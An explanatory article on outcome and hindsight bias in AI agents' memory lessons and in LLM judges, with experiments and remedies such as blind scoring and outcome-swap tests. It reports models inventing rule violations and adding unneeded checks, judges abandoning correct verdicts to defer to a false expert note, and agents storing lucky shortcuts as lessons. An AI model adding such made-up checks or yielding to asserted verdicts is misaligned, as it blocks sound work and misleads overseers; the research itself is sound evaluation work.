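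In other cases, the writer was also at fault. After a chance failure in a task about building software, Grok 4.7 wrote that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." According to the log, failures in that task were also independent, so the success rate was the best guide available, but the reader of this lesson chose the worse tool.

Claude Opus 5.5 handled such a failure differently in a task about booking shipments. The better tool had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. Opus 5.5 wrote that the choice had been sound and that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". It advised future runs to keep using the better tool. Because the error message showed only that no confirmation had arrived, it also advised checking whether the booking existed before making it again.

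Opus 5.5 chose the better tool after reading this lesson, but it also did so when given the irrelevant fact, and even when ordered to use the worse tool. Its choice is therefore weak evidence that the lesson's wording protected it. Nakayashiki selected the examples by fixed rules but did not measure how often lessons take each form. The number of lessons that name the worse tool is a poor warning sign. Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons from chance failures, more than any other model, and Grok 4.7 named it in none.

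### Looking for a fault that isn't there

Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of ReasoningBank's failure instruction explains why failures misled readers and lucky successes did not. Having to explain why a run failed, and how to prevent that next time, may lead a model to write as though the agent should have acted differently. In ReasoningBank's published code, the model is also asked for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which encourages advice such as switching tools. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log contains a reason not to recommend the worse tool.

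*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such wording matters. It studies systems in which a model improves the software around an agent by adding automatic checks. The researchers gave five models records of a simple board game and a menu of checks they could add, one of which blocked illegal special moves. In one set of records, every move was legal and marked as legal, but some games happened to use the same square repeatedly.

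In 15 of 60 trials, a model added the check for illegal special moves, typically because it treated the repeated square as breaking a rule that the game did not have. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. No model added the check when no square repeated.

The original instruction told the models they were looking at failing games. When Wang and colleagues replaced this with neutral wording, the number of invented faults fell from 15 to 0. It also fell to 0 when they kept the original instruction but added a sentence saying that the list of rules was complete. Like the statement about independent failures in Nakayashiki's logs, that sentence rules out an explanation a model might otherwise supply.

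The parallel is incomplete because nothing had gone wrong in the board games, whereas Nakayashiki's runs had failed, and the only unwarranted assumption was that the failure had a preventable cause. In Nakayashiki's scripts, the agent also cited reliability when it called the better tool but gave no reason when it called the worse one. This difference might explain the gap between failures and successes.

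Neutral wording may also be less effective in a system that repeatedly prompts models for additions. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models a neutral instruction and let them add checks over four rounds but not remove any. The unnecessary check was present in 1 of 60 trials after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. It never appeared when the system accepted a check only if the model could point to a real violation that the check would have stopped. ReasoningBank also adds to its memory without removing anything, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

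### Two changes to the instruction

Nakayashiki also tried two alternatives to ReasoningBank's instructions. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used one instruction for both successes and failures, and told the model to say so if the approach to the task needed no change.

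The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, in percent.

| Model | Original instructions | With decision-quality note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
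| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Both changes reduced the average, but the decision-quality note made no clear difference for Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4. The single instruction worked for all of the six most affected models except Mistral Large 4. It combined neutral wording with the option to change nothing, so it is unclear which of the two caused the improvement.

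A model that readily concludes nothing needs to change might also miss a tool that really has broken. Nakayashiki could not test for this because every failure in the experiment was temporary. Before adopting a new instruction, a developer would want to know that the model still learns from informative failures.

### From one lesson to a growing memory

In Nakayashiki's experiment, each reader saw one note once and named a tool without running it. The results do not show why the lesson changed the choice. Readers given a lesson from a failure were in effect told about the failure twice, in the report of the previous run and in the lesson, and the repetition might have mattered more than the advice. Nakayashiki proposes giving some readers a note that records the failure without interpreting it.

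The models also wrote lessons about scripted runs rather than their own. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that this can matter in tests of whether agents rely on out-of-date experience. Agents succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers had scripted the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, but 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. That experiment did not involve chance failures, so it is a reason for caution about scripted runs but not evidence that Nakayashiki's estimate is too low.

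In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank over whole sequences of web tasks, using a newer model and the benchmark's own results instead of a model judge's. With the tasks in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, memory raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. With the tasks in random order, memory lowered it by 4.5 points. Results also tended to vary more between repeated runs when memory was used. On one set of 180 tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with it.

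Chance is only one possible cause of bad lessons. Many of the lessons recommended things the agent couldn't do, such as calling a programming interface when it had only a web browser. Others came from misleading results: the benchmark sometimes wrongly scored a correct answer as a failure, and the model then wrote a lesson to correct a mistake the agent hadn't made.

Lucky successes also entered the memory. When a map website was slow to load, the agent estimated distances with a formula that gives the shortest path over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the model recorded the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

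*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a less certain case, in which a robot agent practised putting a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successes, the pen already seemed to be in place when a late adjustment triggered the success signal. The agent acknowledged in its notes that the adjustment might not have caused the success, but still recommended it. It then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests, though the task may simply have been hard.

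These cases suggest that the near-zero effect of lucky successes in Nakayashiki's experiment may not hold more widely. Nakayashiki's readers had a log of hundreds of runs showing that the lucky tool was the worse one, but the agent using the map website had no record of how often its formula gave the wrong distance.

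## Ways to limit the effect of a known outcome on a judge

A developer who wants a judge to rate decisions fairly can change the judge's instructions, what it sees, when it sees it, or the model itself. Researchers have tried all of these, but seldom to limit the effect of a known outcome. Of the model experiments in this section, only Jhang's and those in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) varied whether a model was told how something had turned out. Most of the others tested other information that a judge should disregard, such as an applicant's race, a label saying who wrote a text, a reviewer's false verdict or a user's mistaken complaint.

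Unlike an applicant's race, which is never evidence that they deserve a loan, a failed run is sometimes evidence of a mistake. Hiding information works the same way whatever the information is. An instruction to disregard information relies on the judge to work out what it would have thought without that information, so success with one kind is weaker evidence of success with another.

### Telling the judge to ignore the result

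Telling judges to ignore a known outcome is easy, but it has a weak record in people. It did little to reduce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's students. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites later experiments in which people could not set knowledge aside even when they were told to or had an incentive to.

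Christian and Mazor tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and used each model's answer to a version that mentioned neither as its blind answer. They measured each answer by the logarithm of the odds of "yes". On this scale, a shift of 1.34 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer.

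| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a copy of the text without them, with the original still in view | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved individual answers further from the blind ones. When told to ignore race and gender, both models became more likely to say "yes" overall. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men slightly, but it favoured women by a larger margin when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. A judge told to ignore failures might likewise become lenient towards every failed run, including those that deserve a low score.

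Newer models may overcorrect too, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed to when Jhang told it to set a result aside. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how information about an earlier evaluation of the same work affected judges. For the one model and numerical task used to test remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the information's effect.

If a developer does use an instruction, its wording and position matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date. "Use only information available before [date]" worked better than "Assume today is [date]", and placing the instruction before the question worked better than placing it after. A developer could similarly begin a judge's prompt by stating which parts of the record the agent had seen when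 it chose. In Nakayashiki's experiment, asking about decision quality also helped some but not all of the models that wrote lessons.

### Considering other endings

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) asked people who had learned the result of a scientific study to consider how they would have explained a different result. This reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. The method probably works best when the judge has to think of only one or two alternatives, because struggling to think of more can make other results seem unlikely.

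A developer can also show the judge both endings, which made some of the 2023 models less sensitive to the outcome but made one more sensitive. For a single tool call, this only requires replacing an error message with a success message. In a run of 60 turns, a different result could have changed everything the agent did after the call, so someone would have to write or simulate the rest of the run.

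Asking for several estimates is another attempt to stop a judge from settling on one version of events. Averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. Jhang tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates in one answer would help similarly, with mixed results. In one check, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was to have happened, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

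Jhang then measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them to average the estimates. On probability problems with known answers, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points, while using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The longer answer format itself evidently changed the estimates. It also uses more tokens, so a developer would need to measure a benefit for the particular judge before adopting it.

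### Hiding the result

A language model can get a judgment from a copy of itself that hasn't seen the outcome, which a person can't do. Christian and Mazor used this approach to withhold race and gender. They gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, so the model could remove those details from a case, send the rest to the copy, and read the copy's answer before deciding.

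When the models were left to do this themselves, they used the tool in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. They also didn't always remove the information fully. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent, and Qwen2.5-7B left them in 78%. Christian and Mazor therefore separately tested how the models responded to an answer to a properly edited prompt. Both models mostly followed it. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no remedy, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

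The method worked less well for 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. A judge that sees both a blind verdict and the result could likewise overrule the verdict selectively. A developer can prevent this by recording the copy's verdict as the score, which then requires only editing the record and making one call to the copy.

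Outcomes are harder to remove from an agent's run than from a loan application, because deleting the final score still leaves error messages, repeated attempts and apologies that show something went wrong. A cleaner method is to show the judge the run one step at a time. The judge scores the call to tool A before seeing what A returned, and the program running the judge stores that score so the judge can't revise it. The judge then reads the result, such as an error message, before scoring the next step, just as the agent read it before taking that step. This method requires many short answers from the judge, but not a separate edited copy of the run for each step.

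Hiding the ending also fails if the judge already knows it. According to *HindsightBench* (2026), earlier research found that even after researchers remove the names from dated historical cases, models making decisions about them can still benefit from knowing what came next. This is unlikely to matter for last night's customer export, but it could matter for a public software bug fixed years ago.

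### Fixing the verdict before the reveal

A judge may eventually need to see the result, for example to explain a failure to the operator. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested whether writing an assessment first keeps a model from being swayed by what it learns next, using a user's complaint in place of the outcome. The idea comes from advice that people write down what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they see how a decision turns out.

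The agent first listed its main claims about its work, its confidence in each and any checks that supported them. After the complaint, it consulted the list and followed a rule to keep well-supported work if the complaint was vague and investigate if it named a specific problem. Five Gemini models did this for 15 sound reports and calculations that received mistaken complaints and 5 flawed ones that received valid corrections.

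| Method | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before, without confidence figures | 42.7% | 92% |
| Record written before, with confidence figures | 12.0% | 92% |

The same list and rule helped little when the agent wrote the list after reading the complaint, so most of the benefit came from writing it beforehand. In a separate test on software patches, neither the list nor the rule was enough alone. This suggests that a judge who scores a run before learning its result would also need a rule about what the result may change.

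An early record can also make a mistake harder to correct. Some of the smaller Gemini models started a financial calculation wrongly, then kept their answer even when given a helpful hint. Writing a record at every turn also adds a model call each time. While coding work was still unfinished, Bui had the agent write a record only when its confidence was below 0.9, which cut the tokens used for records by 85% and led to more real bugs being fixed.

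*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, on models that compare two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports them with quotations. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, which it can no longer edit, and the scores determine the verdict.

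In the Reveal-After condition, the judge first saw false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, and gave a verdict. It then saw the true labels and could change its verdict. The condition therefore did not test the effect of showing an outcome after a blind verdict. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels should not have mattered. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76 to 85% of the time, while judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed it 5 to 22% of the time.

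Some of this stability could come from ties, because Proof-Before-Preference judges called 82 to 94% of pairs equal when they saw no labels. But judges that considered the same four criteria without locked notes also called most pairs equal, and still changed about 80% of their verdicts after seeing the labels. The five judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The procedure also needs several prompts in sequence.

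### Training a model to reject later information

Ding and colleagues trained models to recognise when an answer uses information from after a given date. For example, a description of Twitter written as if in May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk later bought it. A stronger model wrote critiques of candidate answers that identified any facts from after the cutoff, explained the problem and gave a verdict. A smaller model then learned to produce these critiques. After this training, it answered new questions without writing a critique first.

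Before training, Qwen2.5-7B revealed later information in 76.8% of answers to questions about single events. Asking it to check its own answers reduced this to 29.5%, training it on correct answers to 35.5%, and training it on critiques to 0.8%. A model can avoid revealing an event by declining to answer, so longer passages are a better test of whether it remained useful. In those passages, training on critiques reduced the share of claims that used later information from 21.8% to 14.0% and raised accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true, the share was 22.0%.

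A developer could write similar critiques of judges' verdicts, for example that a low score for calling A relied on an error message that the agent had not yet seen. This would require training data and access to the judge's weights. It would also need its own test, because Ding and colleagues studied facts remembered from training, not a result given in the prompt.

### Letting the judge check the evidence

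A judge that can run the agent's code or query its database can still be swayed by a stated result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on five sets of agent runs. They had each judge assess a run three times and took the majority verdict as its usual one. The judge then assessed the run again with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

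In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run because the note said it was incomplete. In 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. More investigation would not prevent these reversals. On four of the five sets, judges reversed more correct verdicts when the note claimed failure than when it claimed success.

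Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's usual verdict, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong. The table shows how often the note made a right verdict wrong and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Remedy | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to stated verdicts | 5% | 12% |
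| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass to overturn failing verdicts without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning did much better than the instructions in Christian and Mazor's experiment, but the models and tasks differ, and Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see. The warning saved 13% of the right verdicts but also prevented corrections to 18% of the wrong ones, so under these conditions it raises overall accuracy only if the judge is right more than 58% of the time.

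Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should teach judges to check a stated verdict against the evidence rather than hide the verdict from them. About a third of the helpful reversals occurred because the note prompted the judge to investigate better. This argument is strongest when the judge must decide whether the task succeeded. If the judge must instead decide whether calling A was sound, even a true report of failure may be irrelevant, and checking that the export really failed won't help.

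### What a judge loses without the result

The main argument against hiding results is that a failure can reveal a real mistake. Suppose the export agent called A with the date in the wrong format, although it had read the correct format in the tool's documentation. A judge might miss this when reading the call but notice it after seeing an error message about the date. The agent had the information it needed, so lowering its score would be fair. If the judge's record is incomplete, the result is also evidence of how careful the agent was, by Bayes' rule, and hiding the result removes that evidence.

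*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows how much reading a complete case can help a model find useful evidence. In one condition, a model diagnosed patients by requesting one piece of evidence at a time. In the other, it read the finished case, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh session then diagnosed the patient from the initial description and the chosen facts. Accuracy was 33.1% after three requests and 73.5% with three facts picked from the finished case.

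Some requests returned nothing new, so three requests produced only about two facts on average. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts, hindsight still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. When a diagnosis was wrong, adding the fact ranked first in hindsight also corrected it far more often than adding another fact from the same case. The comparison favours hindsight somewhat, because Ling included only the 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly when it had all the facts.

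These results support using hindsight to search for causes, but they also give reason for caution about using it to assign blame. The model that chose facts in hindsight could see what each test had found, while the model working forwards could not, so the second model's failure to request the most useful test doesn't show that it chose badly. Ling cautions against treating the whole gap as avoidable.

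Some judges may also be too weak to give useful scores without knowing the outcome. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, researchers had judges score agents' runs without seeing how they ended. They then tested whether the scores helped predict a later consequence better than the run's outcome and cost alone. They measured that consequence with material that neither the agent nor the judge had seen. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters improved the predictions, but scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters made no detectable difference.

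Showing the outcome to the smaller judges would not necessarily solve this. The researchers tested it on two judges, and the outcome each judge was shown moved its scores more than the evidence about the process did. A score that mostly repeats the outcome adds little to the ordinary reward in training. A developer with such a judge may do better to use the reward alone or get a stronger judge.

### Scoring first and looking for causes afterwards

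A two-pass design would keep the result out of the score while still using it to find mistakes:

1. In the first pass, a judge scores each step before seeing what the step led to, and a program stores the scores.
2. In the second pass, a judge reads the whole run and looks for causes of the result. For each fault it reports, it must quote something the agent had already seen that should have changed its choice.
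3. A fresh copy of the judge, which has not seen the result, reads the record up to that step, the alleged fault and the quotation. The program changes the stored score only if this copy agrees.

In the two-tool example, the second judge might call A unreliable, citing its 24 failures in 240 runs. The fresh copy also has B's failure rate, which is higher, and should reject the objection. If the second judge instead quotes the documentation about the date format, the fresh copy can confirm the mistake and lower the score.

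It is unclear whether anyone has tested this whole design. The blind scores in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* resemble the first pass, and Bui's results suggest that recording such scores early would help. The final check is less certain to help, because the closest remedy in Brown and colleagues' experiment, a second pass that looked for specific evidence behind failing verdicts, hardly reduced the harmful reversals. The fresh copy might also accept an accusation because another judge made it, or guess from the accusation that the run failed.

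The developer should apply the second pass to successful runs too. Otherwise the judge would give extra scrutiny to actions that tend to precede failures, and any false accusations would fall on those actions. This could recreate the uneven blame that teaches an agent to avoid worthwhile rescue attempts. Covering every run would require two full readings and some short checks per run, though a developer could save money by using the second pass on a random sample.

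### Running an outcome-swap test

A developer can find out whether a judge needs any of these remedies by testing it with the prompt and answer format it will use in practice.

The developer invents about 100 tasks, so that the judge can't remember how they ended. In each task, the agent chooses between two options with equal costs and stated success rates. The developer also states that failures are independent and that the agent had no other information. For each task, the developer writes one record of a sound choice and one of a poor choice. Each record has three versions, one ending in success, one ending in failure, and one stopping before the result. The success and failure endings should be similar in length and tone, and neither should contain new information about the tools.

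**Measure.** The judge rates how sound the choice was, given what the agent knew, from 0 to 100. It sees each version several times in separate sessions. For each record,

outcome shift = average rating after success − average rating after failure

The developer averages the shifts over all the tasks and calculates the uncertainty from the variation between tasks, because repeated answers about one task are not independent evidence. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 tasks give a 95% interval of about 3 points either side of the average. The developer can also compare the average size of the shifts, ignoring their direction, with the ordinary variation between repeated answers, because a judge that is too harsh on some failures and too lenient on others could have an average shift of zero.

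Suppose a judge gives these average ratings, which are invented for illustration:

| Choice | After success | No ending | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 88 | 85 | 70 |
| Poor | 45 | 40 | 30 |

The outcome shifts the rating by 18 points for sound choices and 15 for poor ones. Comparison with the versions without an ending shows that failures lower the rating more than successes raise it. Without an ending, sound choices rate 45 points higher than poor ones, so the outcome affects the rating a little over a third as much as the quality of the decision does. Measuring that gap also catches a useless judge that would otherwise pass, such as one that gives every record 70 and so has no outcome shift.

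The shift in this test should be zero. If the interval excludes zero, the developer should first recheck the endings for stray information about the decision, then ask the judge, in new sessions, what chance of failure the chosen tool had before the result was known. If the judge's answer stays at the stated rate, the shift is outcome bias. A higher answer after a failure suggests that hindsight bias explains part of the shift.

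A remedy should reduce the shift without making the judge miss real faults. To check this, the developer can add records in which the agent made a visible mistake, such as using the wrong date format, and the failure is evidence of that mistake. Each needs a matching record with the same failure but no mistake. *trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that, without such pairs, a test can credit a judge with detecting faults that it can't detect. For example, a judge that marks down every failed run would appear to have found all the mistakes in those runs.

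Even a clear shift in ratings may not change which action an agent learns to prefer. With the ratings in the table, a sound choice that succeeds 90% of the time would average 86 and a poor one that succeeds 60% of the time would average 39, so the sound choice would still score much higher. The shift is more worrying if failure lowers the ratings of one kind of action far more than another, or if a sound choice that failed scores below a poor one that succeeded. In the second case, a method that learns from single runs could learn to prefer the poor choice even though the sound one has the higher average.
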